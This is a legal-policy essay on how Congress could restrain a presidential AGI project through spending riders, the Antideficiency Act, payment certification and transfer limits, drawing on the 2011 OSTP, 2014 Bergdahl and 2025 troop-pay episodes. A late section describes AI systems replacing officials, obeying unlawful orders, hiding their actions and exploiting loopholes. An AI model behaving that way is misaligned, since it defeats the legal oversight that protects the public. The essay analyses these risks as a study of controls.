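One settled limit on riders is that Congress cannot use them to do what the Constitution forbids it to do by ordinary law. In 1871 the Supreme Court struck down an appropriations provision that weakened the effect of presidential pardons. In 1946 it struck down another that cut off the pay of named officials whom Congress considered disloyal, because it punished them without a trial.

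The dispute is over the president's own powers, above all in military and foreign affairs. The executive branch has claimed since 1860 that it may disregard some riders that intrude on these powers. According to Stiff, its lawyers accept that Congress can refuse to fund a programme it created by statute, but they deny that Congress can make the president give up constitutional discretion in return for money. They also hold that Congress cannot withhold the minimum funding he needs to carry out a duty the Constitution gives him. An AGI project is not such a duty on any ordinary reading, but a president could try to make it one by calling the project essential to his command of the armed forces.

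Price proposes sorting these claims by first asking whether a president could exercise the power if Congress paid for nothing but his salary. He could still veto a bill, pardon a prisoner or dismiss an official. These powers are "resource-independent", and Congress may not control them through riders, partly because several of them exist to check Congress. A president cannot fight a war or run a police force on his salary, so military force and law enforcement are "resource-dependent", and Congress has almost complete freedom to limit the money for them. It could even deny funds for any use of nuclear weapons that it had not approved in advance.

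Under this test, Congress could attach the sample rider to funding for an AGI project, even one the president described as a weapon, because training an AGI takes chips, electricity and staff, all of which have to be paid for. Congress would have a weaker case if it funded a military AI system on the condition that the system take orders from a board the president could not overrule, because Price counts supervising the armed forces as a resource-independent power.

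A president may have some room to act against a funding limit in an emergency that Congress could not reasonably have foreseen. He might claim that a rival's sudden breakthrough had made an immediate training run necessary. Congress could weaken that claim by writing into the law that it had considered a rival's breakthrough and wanted the audit anyway.

Diplomacy is harder to classify. Presidents can talk to foreign leaders in person, but most diplomacy needs paid staff, so Price thinks it would fit better among the resource-dependent powers. But presidents have defied limits on it so often that he accepts they may have moved it out of Congress's control. He therefore proposes a compromise, which he calls an antimanipulation principle, under which Congress may decide how generously to fund an embassy or a bureau but may not use money to steer a particular decision that belongs to the president.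 For example, Congress could decline to create an office for AI diplomacy, but it could not fund an envoy to negotiate an AI treaty on the condition that the envoy not support inspections.

This is one scholar's theory, and it does not bind the courts or the executive branch. Its treatment of diplomacy also exposes a weakness. If presidents gained control of diplomacy partly by ignoring riders, a president who ignored enough military riders might hope for the same result. So far there is little precedent for this. Price cites a survey by David Barron and Marty Lederman of presidents' responses to limits on military force up to 2008, which found only one clear violation of a funding restriction, when President Ford used troops to evacuate people from Vietnam and Cambodia in 1975. That record probably makes riders look slightly more effective than they are, because presidents can bargain away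 or veto the ones they would be most tempted to break.

### The science office and China, 2011

In April 2011 Congress barred NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from using their funds to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" unless a later law authorized it. President Obama signed the bill. Three weeks later the science office's director, John Holdren, took part in several days of talks with Chinese officials in Washington on subjects including intellectual property and climate science, and his office hosted a dinner for them.

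In total, this cost about $3,500, including the dinner and the time of nine employees. GAO concluded in *Office of Science and Technology Policy* (Armstrong, 2011) that the spending broke the law, because the ban was clear and the office did not deny doing what it prohibited. Congress had made no money available for that purpose, so any spending on it also violated the Antideficiency Act, which carries penalties for officials. GAO refused to consider whether the rider was constitutional, because it leaves that question to the courts and applies a law as written until a court strikes it down.

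The Department of Justice (2011) reached the opposite result by considering whether the rider was constitutional, a question GAO had left alone. *Unconstitutional Restrictions on Activities of the Office of Science and Technology Policy* concluded that most if not all of the activities it considered fell within the president's exclusive power over diplomacy, and that the office's staff could take part as his agents. Holdren told a House hearing that the department had advised him to defy the rider, according to Physics Today's *Holdren's China talks may result in big budget cut for OSTP*.

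Price, who worked in the Justice Department office that wrote the opinion from 2009 to 2012, defends the result on narrower grounds. A science agreement already named the head of the White House office as the American contact for China. He was arguably the natural person for the job, so Congress may have manipulated the president's diplomacy by barring him from it. A similar ban on an official with no such role would be easier to defend. An AGI project's chief scientist, for example, would have trouble claiming a constitutional right to hold talks in Beijing at public expense.

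The House Appropriations Committee responded by proposing $3 million for the science office for 2012, less than half of what it had received the year before. SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Chastise, Cut OSTP Because of China Dealings* quotes the committee's complaint that the White House had raised no concerns about the ban while Congress was considering it. Congress kept renewing the ban in later years, and the office continued its diplomatic contacts with China.

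### The Bergdahl exchange, 2014

The second case involved a larger sum and a condition that was easier to meet. Congress had barred the Pentagon from using its 2014 appropriation to transfer prisoners from Guantánamo Bay to another country unless it followed a separate defence law, which required the defence secretary to notify certain committees at least 30 days before a transfer. On 31 May 2014 the Pentagon sent five prisoners to Qatar in exchange for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl, an American soldier held by the Taliban. Its written notice to Congress was dated the same day.

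The transfer cost $988,400, which came from the Army's operation and maintenance account. GAO's *Department of Defense* (2014) found that the Pentagon had violated the rider and also the Antideficiency Act, because no money was legally available for the transfer without the notice.

The Pentagon argued first that the rider banned only unlawful transfers, and that this one was lawful despite the missing notice because the defence secretary had made the security findings that the law required. GAO replied that this reading would make the notice requirement meaningless. The Pentagon also argued that giving thirty days' notice would have interfered with the president's constitutional responsibility to protect US soldiers and American lives abroad. GAO again declined to rule on the Constitution. A Pentagon spokesman said that the recovery had been lawful and that the Justice Department agreed,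 according to The Spokesman-Review's *GAO lawyer*.

Price sides with Congress here. An urgent, unforeseeable need might have justified the exchange, but Congress evidently knew when it passed the rider that the government might trade Guantánamo prisoners. He also finds no constitutional reason to read the notice requirement narrowly, because Congress has broad authority over military resources.

In both disputes the administration had finished what it wanted to do before GAO gave an opinion. The talks with China lasted five days and the exchange took one. An AGI project would be slower, since a large cluster can take years to build and a training run can take months. Congress would have more time to respond to a breach if it learned of the breach while work was still under way. The sums would also be much larger. A company asked to build an $8 billion cluster would want to be sure the government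 could lawfully pay for it, and a Justice Department opinion might not reassure the company's lenders.

### The fiscal 2026 guardrails

In the spending laws for fiscal year 2026, Congress tried to use riders to limit the president's wider control of spending. The package contained dozens of measures meant to restrict what the administration could do with funding, according to a February 2026 New York Times report relayed by the budget blog fedbudgetguy. The report called them "quiet bipartisan resistance". The Senate had just rejected a stronger measure, a permanent ban on pocket rescissions, in which a president cancels money by withholding it until it expires.

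OMB's communications director, Rachel Cauley, said that "none of our executive authorities to control spending were compromised" by the bills, and that this had been a red line in the negotiations. The blog takes her to mean that OMB would ignore the new provisions. She could also have meant that OMB had negotiated text that left its powers intact, in which case the provisions were weak as written. Either way, Congress and OMB gave different accounts of what the negotiations had achieved.

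Agencies follow some riders that a president dislikes. Stiff cites a 2007 GAO review of 19 spending provisions that President George W. Bush had objected to. Agencies had carried out 10 of them as written. Civil servants have their own reasons to comply, and a president's objection does not always come with an order to disobey.

Congress had not finished the annual bills for fiscal 2027 by the end of November, so it is still unsettled whether the guardrails will continue. Stopgap laws normally carry forward the previous year's conditions along with its money, so the 2026 provisions probably still apply for now. The current stopgap also blocks grant rules that would let senior political officials cancel grants they considered inconsistent with the administration's policy. The block had some Republican support. Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, said in July that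 she opposed the new rule and hoped to delay it, according to fedbudgetguy.

### Approval before deployment

Because a rider written in advance can cover only the dangers that Congress has thought of, O'Keefe (2026) proposes in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that Congress should also judge particular AI systems before the executive branch uses them. His proposal is modelled loosely on the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. He argues that if one AI system can do the work of a department, its design matters at least as much as the choice of the department's head, and the system might obey orders that human staff would refuse.

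Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases", the government functions in which AI would be most open to abuse. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of troops at home. His example is a system that combines lawfully collected data from many agencies, looks for crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. Such a system could catch many real criminals, but a government could also use it against political opponents and spare its allies. Those opponents would find selective prosecution very hard to prove.

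The law would then ban AI from those functions unless Congress had approved it. To seek approval, the president would send Congress a description of the system, its safeguards, its permitted users and its test results. Congress could demand changes, set an expiry date and provide that any breach of the safeguards cancelled the approval. It would grant approval by passing an ordinary law, which avoids the constitutional problem with committee approvals. Officials and vendors who wilfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties.

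O'Keefe's proposal would do little to stop an executive AGI project from building its system. He wants Congress to approve testing and development in advance, and to fund them generously, because the president cannot propose a system that nobody has been allowed to build. His ban would apply when the government wanted to use an AGI in one of the protected functions, and it would exempt narrow AI systems, which seem unlikely to replace civil servants on a dangerous scale. The sample rider applies earlier, at the training run, so Congress might want both. Congress could also write the ban as a limit on funds, which would give it the stronger legal basis that Price's theory offers for limits on policing and military force.

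O'Keefe concedes that Congress is unpopular and gridlocked, and that asking it for detailed judgments about AI safety could leave the government unable to use technology it needs. He argues that an unsupervised transformation of the executive branch would be worse, and points out that early Congresses controlled military spending down to soldiers' daily rations. He also wants Congress to have its own experts, in a Congressional AI Research Office (CAIRO) with separate majority and minority staffs and some shared nonpartisan staff. They would test systems themselves, check the executive branch's evaluations and examine classified proposals on secure computers.

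CAIRO is a good answer to the complaint that members of Congress don't understand AI. It doesn't do much about gridlock, and O'Keefe doubts that the new resources would wake Congress "from its current slumber". Under his scheme, though, the ban would stay in place if Congress deadlocked, and the president would have to find the votes to lift it. The ban would also delay useful systems, perhaps for years, and agencies would be tempted to describe a working system as a test. Congress would have to enact the ban first, overriding a veto if the president opposed it, unless it could put the ban into a bill he needed.

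## The Antideficiency Act and the officials who must sign

A president cannot buy computing chips by himself. One official has to sign the contract, and others have to confirm that the money exists and approve each payment. The Antideficiency Act gives these officials a personal reason to refuse when Congress has not provided the money, because an official who commits the government to spending anyway can lose his job and, if he acted deliberately, go to prison. How much the Act helps Congress depends on whether officials expect it to be enforced.

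Congress passed the first provisions of the Antideficiency Act in 1870 to stop "coercive deficiencies," in which an agency used up its year's money in a few months and Congress had to provide more or let the work stop. According to the Congressional Research Service, a congressman complained in 1843 that Congress had provided $1 million and the navy secretary had hired enough workers to exhaust $2 million, leaving Congress to take the blame for dismissing them. A president could do much the same by spending an AGI project's money early, so that Congress had to provide more or leave a computing cluster half-built.

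### What the Act forbids

The Act's central provision bars officials from committing or spending more than an appropriation makes available, or committing money before Congress has appropriated it, unless another law allows it. Signing such a commitment is itself a violation. An Energy Department official who signs an $8 billion contract against a $6 billion appropriation breaks the law that day, even if the department later cancels the contract.

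The Act also bars agencies from accepting voluntary services, except in emergencies involving human life or property. The ban dates from 1884, when temporary staff at the Indian Office, which had no money for their wages, asked Congress to pay them for work they had already done. Congress paid them and then prohibited the practice. The Justice Department reads the ban as covering only people who might later claim payment. It would therefore cover engineers who worked on an AGI in the hope that Congress would pay them the next year, but it might not cover a researcher who clearly agreed to work for nothing, provided no statute fixed a salary for the post.

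An agency must also stay within its apportionment from OMB. Suppose Congress appropriated $10 billion for two years and OMB released it in eight quarterly portions of $1.25 billion. An official who signed the $8 billion contract in the first quarter would violate the Act, even though the full appropriation would cover it. This part of the Act does little to restrain a president who wants to spend, because he can have OMB release the rest at any time.

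An agency that violates the Act must report the violation to the president, Congress and the Comptroller General. Supervisors can suspend the responsible official without pay or dismiss him. A court can punish a knowing and wilful violation with a fine of up to $5,000, up to two years in prison, or both.

### Spending for a forbidden purpose

An official can violate the Act even when the agency has plenty of money left. If Congress forbids a use of an appropriation, the amount available for that use is zero, so any spending on it violates the Act. GAO found violations on this basis in the science office's talks with China and in the Bergdahl exchange. The Justice Department accepts the same reasoning for caps and conditions in the law that provides the money.

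GAO and the Justice Department disagree about spending conditions that Congress puts in laws other than the one that made the appropriation. GAO thinks a ban in any statute makes the money unavailable, so spending it violates the Antideficiency Act. The Justice Department looks only at the law that made the appropriation. In its view, an official who ignores a ban in another statute has broken the law but has not violated the Antideficiency Act, so he does not face that Act's penalties.

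This leaves a gap in the tighter version of the sample rider, which covers money from "this or any earlier Act". Suppose Congress puts that rider in the Energy Department's spending law and the Pentagon pays for the training run out of an earlier defence appropriation. The payment would be unlawful, but the Justice Department would probably say that nobody could go to prison for it. To close the gap, Congress would have to repeat the rider in every spending law that might fund the project, or state in each of those laws that the rider applies to it, and it doesn't generally do either.

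Violations of this kind can also be hard to spot. *Department of Energy* (2026), a GAO decision of 4 June, examined the enacted funding figures that the department gave Congress for fiscal 2025, when it was funded by a continuing resolution. GAO concluded that, apart from certain defence-related accounts, the figures should have matched the 2024 amounts but did not. It told the department to report any spending beyond what the law provided as a violation. The department also runs the Genesis Mission, and its next budget documents may be the first place an outsider could notice a similar shift of funds towards an AGI project.

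### A three-year contract with one year of money

Suppose Congress gives the Energy Department $3 billion for fiscal year 2027 to rent computing for an AGI project, and a cloud company offers a good price for a three-year contract at $3 billion a year. An official who signs for all three years would violate the Antideficiency Act both by committing the government to $9 billion when he has $3 billion and by doing so before Congress has appropriated anything for the second and third years.

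A bigger one-year appropriation would not solve the problem, because money appropriated for 2027 ordinarily cannot pay for computing the project will need in 2029. Hardware is easier to fund, because a department that needs a cluster now can order it with this year's money and take delivery later.

The department could lawfully sign for one year with an option to renew. It would owe nothing for 2028 until it exercised the option, which would require new money. It could also sign for all three years if a statute gave it the kind of multiyear contracting authority that the US-China Commission requested.

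A company that has to build a data centre for the contract will want more protection than an option gives it. It might ask for a $2 billion fee if the government fails to renew. But the fee is also a commitment, so the official needs money to cover it when he signs, and he has already used the whole $3 billion on the first year's rent. The company might also ask the government to cover any losses from accidents with the system. GAO has long treated such open-ended promises as violations unless a statute permits them, since nobody can say what they will cost. The company's lawyers also have reason to check for violations, because a court may refuse to enforce a contract that the official had no authority to sign.

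The Pentagon has a little more freedom because an old statute lets it contract for clothing, food, forage, fuel, quarters, transport and medical supplies without enough appropriated money, up to the needs of the current year. A military data centre might just be able to buy generator fuel under this statute, but it could not buy chips.

### AGI work during a shutdown

For most of the Act's history, agencies kept working when their appropriations lapsed and relied on Congress to cover the cost afterwards. Modern shutdowns stem from two opinions issued in the spring of 1980, first by the Comptroller General and then by Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti. Both concluded that employees who work earn a right to pay, so an agency that lets them work without an appropriation is committing money it doesn't have.

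Civiletti's opinion let agencies spend money on an orderly shutdown, and the Justice Department has since developed several grounds for continuing other work. The best known is the exception for emergencies involving human life or property. The work must have a reasonable connection to safety or the protection of property, and delay must be reasonably likely to compromise either to a significant degree. In 1990 Congress added that the exception does not cover "ongoing, regular functions of government" whose suspension would pose no imminent threat. Fighting a fire on federal land and guarding federal prisoners both qualify.

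An AGI project could use this exception to keep guards at the data centre, cool the machines and protect the model from thieves, since GAO accepts that it covers government property. Continuing to train the model is much harder to justify, because engineers save copies during training and can usually stop a run and resume it later without losing much. A president could still argue that a rival would overtake the United States during the lapse and that American lives were at risk. The delay could be substantial, since the shutdown of 2025 lasted 42 days and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Gaps* counts 75 days for the Homeland Security lapse that ended in April 2026. But a race already under way before the lapse looks like an ongoing function, and Congress excluded most ongoing functions from the exception in 1990.

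A president who found the emergency argument too weak could instead cite his constitutional duties. The Justice Department holds that the Act cannot stop him from incurring the costs of performing them, such as the cost of considering a pardon or a bill. It asks whether the Constitution would let him incur the cost if the Act did not exist, and it considers the cost's size and urgency. The size of a multibillion-dollar computing expense would count against it. The current plan of the Department of War (the Pentagon's secondary name), *Guidance for Continuation of Operations During a Lapse of Appropriations* (2026), excepts activities necessary for these duties "as determined by the President or his designee". That wording would let a president classify AGI work as excepted simply by saying so. In January, though, the Pentagon expected to keep no civilian employees at work on this ground,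 compared with 223,889 to protect life and property.

The easiest way to continue is to have money that has not lapsed. In its shutdown plan, the Pentagon expected 182,684 civilians to stay at work because their pay did not come from annual appropriations. The plan also treats work as excepted when a funded activity cannot go on without it. One of its examples is administering a contract funded by the 2025 reconciliation law. An AGI project with multiyear funding for chips could therefore argue that its contract managers had to stay too, even if the funding for their salaries had lapsed. The Justice Department tends to accept this reasoning unless there is a sign that Congress did not want the work to continue, but GAO often rejects it when it sees no clear sign that Congress did.

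The military could also help keep the project going during a shutdown. All of its roughly two million active personnel stay on duty, and the Pentagon's plan lets them replace furloughed civilians as long as they incur no new costs. If the Pentagon ran the project, officers with computing skills could operate the cluster.

A lapse in funding would still hurt parts of the project. During the 2025 shutdown, GovCIO Media & Research quoted experts who expected it to delay the administration's AI orders because the staff responsible for them were furloughed. Agencies also can't make payments from a lapsed appropriation, even for excepted work, so the cloud company would have to keep supplying computing on credit. By the end of a long lapse it might be owed billions, which Congress would find very hard to refuse to pay. This would be another coercive deficiency, created under one of the Act's own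 exceptions.

### How the Pentagon paid the troops in October 2025

During the 2025 shutdown, the Trump administration found money to pay soldiers after the appropriation for their pay had lapsed. Soldiers had to keep working, but their pay came from one-year funds that expired on 30 September, and their first payday of the new fiscal year was 15 October. Congress could have passed a law to pay them, as it did in 2013, but the House had adjourned on 19 September and its Speaker did not call it back.

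On 11 October the Pentagon told Breaking Defense (2025) that it had identified about $8 billion in research and development money left from the previous year, which had not expired because it was available for two years. In *Memorandum on Use of Available Department of War Funds for Military Pay*, President Trump (2025), acting as commander in chief, ordered the Pentagon to pay the troops from any available funds with a "reasonable, logical relationship" to military pay. The AP report *Pentagon accepts $130 million donation to help pay the military* (Toropin and Mascaro, 2025) says the administration told Congress that it had used $6.5 billion. House Appropriations Committee Democrats put the amount taken from research at "over $4 billion", so the exact source of some of the money is unclear.

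The second payday, on 31 October, cost about $5.3 billion. Axios' *White House finds 11th-hour shutdown workaround to pay troops* (2025) reported that $2.5 billion came from a military housing fund in the 2025 reconciliation law, $1.4 billion from research and $1.4 billion from an account for building Navy ships. The housing fund is closer in purpose to soldiers' pay and allowances than the shipbuilding account is. Still, the use of reconciliation money was a surprise, because two weeks earlier Roll Call's *Trump's military pay move puts Congress in the back seat on spending* (2025) had explained that this money couldn't be used for the troops' pay, since it lasted for five years and the Constitution limits army appropriations to two.

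On 23 October the Pentagon also accepted $130 million from an anonymous donor, on the condition that the money help cover service members' pay and benefits. According to the Spokesman-Review, the New York Times identified the donor as Timothy Mellon, a billionaire who had given at least $150 million to Trump's presidential campaign. The gift came to about $100 for each service member, or 2% of the mid-October payroll. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Received $130 Million Anonymous Gift to Pay Troops* (2025) reported doubts about whether the administration could legally use the money, a question of gift law. The gift mattered far less to the troops than the $11.8 billion that the administration had taken from other accounts.

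A senior administration official told Roll Call that research money has a logical connection to pay because research needs people to carry it out. The White House added in talking points that a force that cannot meet its "basic household needs" cannot make good use of new technology. Under an old rule, an agency may not pay an expense from a general account when Congress has provided a specific account for it. The White House argued in the talking points that the specific account had lapsed and no longer existed in law, so the general accounts had become available.

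The Congressional Research Service describes this last step as apparently novel, and is not aware that any attorney general or comptroller general has endorsed it. The step is also dangerous for Congress. Normally, if Congress lets an appropriation expire, the agency has no money for that purpose. Under the White House's theory, the agency may have more money than before, because it can use the general accounts as well.

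Kogan (2025), in *How Trump Violated the Law to Pay the Military*, calls the payments "patently illegal". He works at the left-leaning Center for American Progress and advised the budget director under President Biden, but his argument does not depend on his politics. He points out that the Pentagon could not have transferred the research money to the pay accounts, because those accounts had expired and any money moved into them would have become unusable immediately. The Pentagon instead charged the payroll directly to the research money, which Congress had not provided for that purpose. The White House cited earlier presidents who had spent without clear authority. Kogan replies that most of those cases came before the Antideficiency Act, and that in three of the four later ones Congress passed a law to approve the spending afterwards, which it would not have needed to do if the spending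 had been lawful.

I find Kogan's case convincing. G. William Hoagland, a longtime Republican budget aide in the Senate, also objected, telling Roll Call that Trump's budget moves were without precedent. But few politicians wanted to fight over the troops' pay. Axios reported that the White House expected nobody to sue because stopping soldiers' pay would be so unpopular, and the Democratic congressman Jim Himes admitted that it was "politically tricky". In *Potential violations of the Antideficiency Act* (December 2025), Democracy Forward asked GAO to examine possible violations during the shutdown. GAO does not appear to have ruled on the troops' pay since.

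An AGI project would fit the Pentagon's research accounts far better than a payroll does. Training a new model is research and development by any ordinary definition, and according to Kogan, Congress provided over $140 billion in two-year research money in 2025. If Congress gave the project its own appropriation and then let it lapse, a president could use the talking points to justify funding the project from the research accounts. A clear ban in the defence spending law would be a stronger obstacle than a lapse, because he could not claim that Congress had merely failed to act.

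### Who would enforce the penalties

Nobody has ever been convicted under the Act or, according to Kogan, even prosecuted. Roll Call's *Spending law unenforceable if the president wants to violate it* (2025) adds that formal discipline is rare. GAO can find that an official violated the Act, but only the Justice Department can bring charges, and only the executive branch can suspend or dismiss the official. David Super, a budget law expert at Georgetown, told Roll Call that both remedies depend on agencies "that the White House is keeping under strict political control". If the president and his budget director have declared a payment lawful, a prosecutor who works for the president will not charge the official who made it.

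Most violations that agencies report are very different from the October payments. GAO's *Antideficiency Act Reports* lists nine for fiscal 2025. In one, the Board of Veterans' Appeals overspent its appropriation after it had to give employees back pay. In another, the Labor Department reported in October 2024 a violation of $498,095 that dated from September 2017. By then, the five-year limit for bringing charges had passed.

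That five-year limit extends beyond the current presidency. The next president takes office in January 2029, and the Justice Department would then have until October 2030 to charge anyone over the troops' pay. An official who signed an unlawful AGI contract in 2027 could be charged until 2032. But the president could pardon that official before leaving office, and the next administration might not prosecute anyway. GAO found several violations in the 2018–19 shutdown, and the Biden administration prosecuted nobody for them. Super thinks those violations were less serious than the recent ones, so a future administration might act differently. I doubt it would put much effort into prosecuting officials who paid soldiers.

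Agencies have learned that a GAO ruling has few consequences. In 2021 GAO concluded that the Internal Revenue Service had violated the Act by processing tax payments during an earlier shutdown, but the agency did so again in 2025. Congress did not punish the Pentagon either. The full-year defence appropriation it later passed gave the department $8.4 billion more than it had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). By contrast, when the science office defied a much smaller limit in 2011, House appropriators tried to halve its budget.

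### The officers who approve payments

Separate federal laws can make the officials who handle payments liable for them. Before an agency pays a bill, a certifying officer must confirm that the payment is legal and that the appropriation covers it. A disbursing officer, who works for the Treasury for most civilian agencies, then sends the money. Under section 3528 of title 31 of the US Code, the certifying officer is personally liable to repay the money if the law prohibited the payment. Disbursing officers can also be liable for their own mistakes.

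No civil servant could repay a $3 billion instalment on an AGI contract, so the threat of personal liability works, if it does, by making the certifying official stop and ask whether the payment is legal. The official has a legal right to ask the Comptroller General for a decision before certifying the payment, and asking would alert Congress's own agency while the money was still in the Treasury. This seems to me the most useful part of the system for Congress, because it can work before the payment is made and does not need a prosecutor.

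GAO can excuse an officer who made an unlawful payment in good faith, but generally not if a law specifically prohibited the payment. A rider that names AGI training would therefore make certifying officers more nervous than a vague limit on purpose. But the Justice Department has maintained since 1991 that the Comptroller General, who heads GAO and answers to Congress, has no constitutional power to excuse officers. An officer might then have a GAO decision that a payment is illegal and a Justice Department opinion that it is legal. He would probably follow the Justice Department, since its lawyers would be the ones to sue him for the money, and its opinion would remove much of his reason to refuse.

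The October payments went out on time, so enough officials were willing to process them. Those officials had a presidential order that cited the relevant statute, and they were paying people who had earned the money. An order to pay for a training run that Congress had expressly banned would better test their independence.

### AI systems in place of officials

O'Keefe argues that an executive branch staffed by AI could lose this source of resistance altogether. Soldiers and civil servants have their own duty to obey the law and lack the president's legal protections, so they have good reasons to refuse unlawful orders. A government could build AI systems that always obey and that would not fear prison or worry about their reputations after leaving government. They could also hide what they had done.

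Payment offices would be an obvious place to start automating, because much of their work is comparing documents with rules. Suppose the Energy Department used an AI system to check contracts against appropriations and certify invoices. The Antideficiency Act applies to an "officer or employee", and the threat of a fine or prison sentence would not deter the system. The department would presumably still have a person sign the certificates, but it would need only one person willing to approve whatever the system produced. Today a president who wants an unlawful payment needs the cooperation of several people, any of whom might ask GAO for a ruling or tell a newspaper.

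AI could also make the controls stronger. O'Keefe has argued elsewhere that government AI systems should be built to follow the law, and such a system could compare every payment with every rider, which no human office does. But someone would have to choose which reading of the law the system applied. If OMB had configured it in October 2025, it would have applied OMB's view that research money had a reasonable, logical relationship to soldiers' pay, and done so in every payment office at once. O'Keefe also warns that a law-following AI may be good at finding loopholes.

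Congress could require a named human officer to certify any payment above a certain size, keep that officer personally liable, and have the system send its records directly to GAO. This would cost fairly little. O'Keefe's remedy is the ban on unapproved AI in sensitive government functions, with penalties modeled on the Antideficiency Act. Using that Act as the model is a weakness, given its record. His penalties for vendors look more promising, because a company expects to be in business after the president leaves office and may not want to rely on a pardon.

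### Proposals to strengthen the Act

Kogan wants Congress to add civil penalties and let more people sue over unlawful spending. The criminal fine has hardly changed since 1906, and he calculates that adjusting it for inflation would have raised it to about $185,000. A larger fine would not help much while the Justice Department refuses to prosecute. A civil penalty would be more useful if someone outside the executive branch could seek it, though the courts might object. Congress could also start the five-year limitations period when an agency reports a violation, so that a late report no longer protected violators.

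The Project On Government Oversight's fact sheet *Reclaim Congress's Vital Power of the Purse* calls for more public reporting under the Act, a duty on agencies to cooperate with GAO's investigations, and a permanent law requiring OMB to publish its apportionments. Publishing apportionments would help outsiders see money moving towards an AGI project, provided that OMB complied. In January 2026 a federal court found that OMB was violating the existing disclosure requirement, according to a statement by DeLauro that fedbudgetguy relayed. Better reporting also does little about an agency that believes, sincerely or because it is convenient, that its spending is lawful and so reports no violation.

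Some bills in the current Congress would change the Act's effects in the president's favour. The Prevent Government Shutdowns Act would automatically fund agencies at the previous year's rate whenever appropriations lapsed, in successive two-week periods. This would spare federal workers much hardship, but it would also let an AGI project that had already received money continue when Congress failed to agree on a budget. A single chamber could no longer stop the project by doing nothing. Congress could avoid this by excluding the project from the automatic funding, but it would have to do so before the project began.

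## Moving money that Congress gave for something else

A president whose AGI project has no money of its own could try to use money Congress gave other programmes, probably starting with the Pentagon's. The Pentagon's appropriations for fiscal 2026 were about $839 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*, and one per cent of that would pay for an $8 billion computing cluster.

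The president's officials could choose freely within a broad appropriation, shift money between items in one account (reprogramming), move it to another account (a transfer), or use powers that become available in a declared emergency. The legal obstacles generally grow in that order. One agency can also pay another to do work for it.

| Route | Who decides | Who hears about it | Does a committee's objection bind? |
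|---|---|---|---|
| Choice within a lump sum | The agency | Often nobody | No |
| Reprogramming | The agency | Committees, in advance if the change is large or new | Usually not in law, though agencies tend to comply |
| Pentagon transfer | The defence secretary, with OMB's approval | Congress, promptly; by custom, committees in advance | No, but a refusal by Congress as a whole does |
| Emergency military construction | The president declares the emergency and the defence secretary picks projects | Committees, with a cost estimate | No |
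| Order to another agency | The two agencies | Often nobody | No |

### Choosing within a lump sum

*Lincoln v. Vigil*, which held that committee reports do not legally bind agencies, began when the Indian Health Service closed a programme for disabled children in the Southwest and put the money into a national one. Congress knew about the regional programme but had never named it in an appropriation. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that courts could not review the agency's choice. Courts would likewise be unable to review how an energy secretary divided a lump sum for AI computing among projects.

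The main limit on moving money is the purpose that Congress wrote into the appropriation, but officials can interpret that purpose broadly. In a July 2026 statement listed by fedbudgetguy, two senior Democratic appropriators, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, accused the Energy Department of illegally using carbon-capture funds to prop up coal plants. An AGI project would fit the purpose of most AI appropriations more easily than coal plants fit the purpose of carbon-capture funds.

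The Pentagon has less freedom of this kind. Each year Congress publishes tables showing where it changed the amounts for particular defence projects. Section 8006 of the House-passed defence appropriations text for 2026 gives those tables, and the tables in a classified annex, the force of law. If Congress cut an AI project from $900 million to $200 million in one of them, the lower figure would be legally binding on the Pentagon.

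### Reprogramming

Pentagon officials can make small changes within an account on their own. The Department of War's *Execution Flexibilities for the Department of Defense Appropriations* sets the limit for a research or procurement line at $15 million or 20% of the line, whichever is less. A $60 million AI research line could gain up to $12 million, and a $500 million line up to $15 million. Officials may not use these changes to start a new programme or alter what Congress intended.

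Larger changes, new programmes and changes to items in which Congress has taken a special interest go to the congressional defence committees for advance approval. Most of these rules rest on long-standing agreements with the committees. An agency that ignored an objection would usually not be breaking the law, and under *INS v. Chadha* a committee cannot veto spending by itself. The committee can still cut the agency's budget the next year.

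An objection from Congress can reduce a transfer without stopping it. The Department of War's *Reprogramming Action*, a form from fiscal 2026, proposed starting a classified Air Force programme with $111.5 million from other accounts. Somebody then crossed out part of the funding and wrote "SOURCE DENIED BY CONGRESS", and the total fell to $91.5 million. Congress apparently protected another programme from a $20 million cut, but the new programme still went ahead with most of its money. The public version of the form does not identify the new programme, and the first money for a secret AGI project could be listed in much the same way.

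### Transfers under a ceiling

An agency can move money between accounts only if a statute authorizes it. The Pentagon's main transfer authority is section 8005 of its yearly appropriations act. The House-passed text for 2026 would let the defence secretary transfer up to $6 billion with OMB's approval, compared with $8 billion in fiscal 2025. Transferred money takes on the purpose and lifetime of the account that receives it, so one-year money for training exercises can become two-year money for research.

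A transfer must also pay for "higher priority items, based on unforeseen military requirements", and Congress must not have denied the item. The congressional text forbids the Pentagon to spend money preparing a reprogramming request that does not meet these conditions. The secretary must notify Congress promptly after the transfer. The Pentagon's guide acknowledges that the law requires only this notice, and describes seeking approval in advance as an "understanding" with the committees.

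It is doubtful that an AGI would count as an unforeseen military requirement, because a federal commission called for an AGI programme in November 2024. A more specific need might count, for example if a rival's model suddenly broke into American military networks. The defence secretary makes the initial judgment, and he would probably interpret the requirement generously if the president wanted the project.

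The second test leaves a gap in the funding check. Either chamber can refuse new money by doing nothing, but inaction may not count as a denial. If the president asked for $5 billion for an AGI and the request died in committee, the Pentagon could argue that Congress never denied the request and that the transfer authority was still available. Congress would be much safer stating in the defence appropriations act that it refuses the item.

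The ceiling also has to cover everything else the Pentagon wants to move. On 29 June 2026, the last day for such combined requests, it asked the committees for permission to shift about $4.3 billion. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon seeks to shift $4.3B* (2026) reported that most of the money would go to personnel. The Pentagon proposed to take $612 million from ocean surveillance ships, $191 million from the F-35 and $150 million from upgrades to Stinger missiles. Transfers between military personnel accounts do not count towards the ceiling, but much of this money would come from other accounts.

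By September, the department was "close to the cap", according to Elaine McCusker, a former acting Pentagon comptroller quoted in Breaking Defense's *What options does the Pentagon have* (2026). In July, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had asked senators for another $6 billion of transfer authority as part of the Iran war request. The Department of War's *FY26 Supplemental Written Statement* (2026) says he wanted the authority in order to move money among munitions. It also lists "advanced computing" within an $11.6 billion group of items, without giving computing its own figure. In a year like this, an AGI project would have to compete with the war for the remaining transfer authority.

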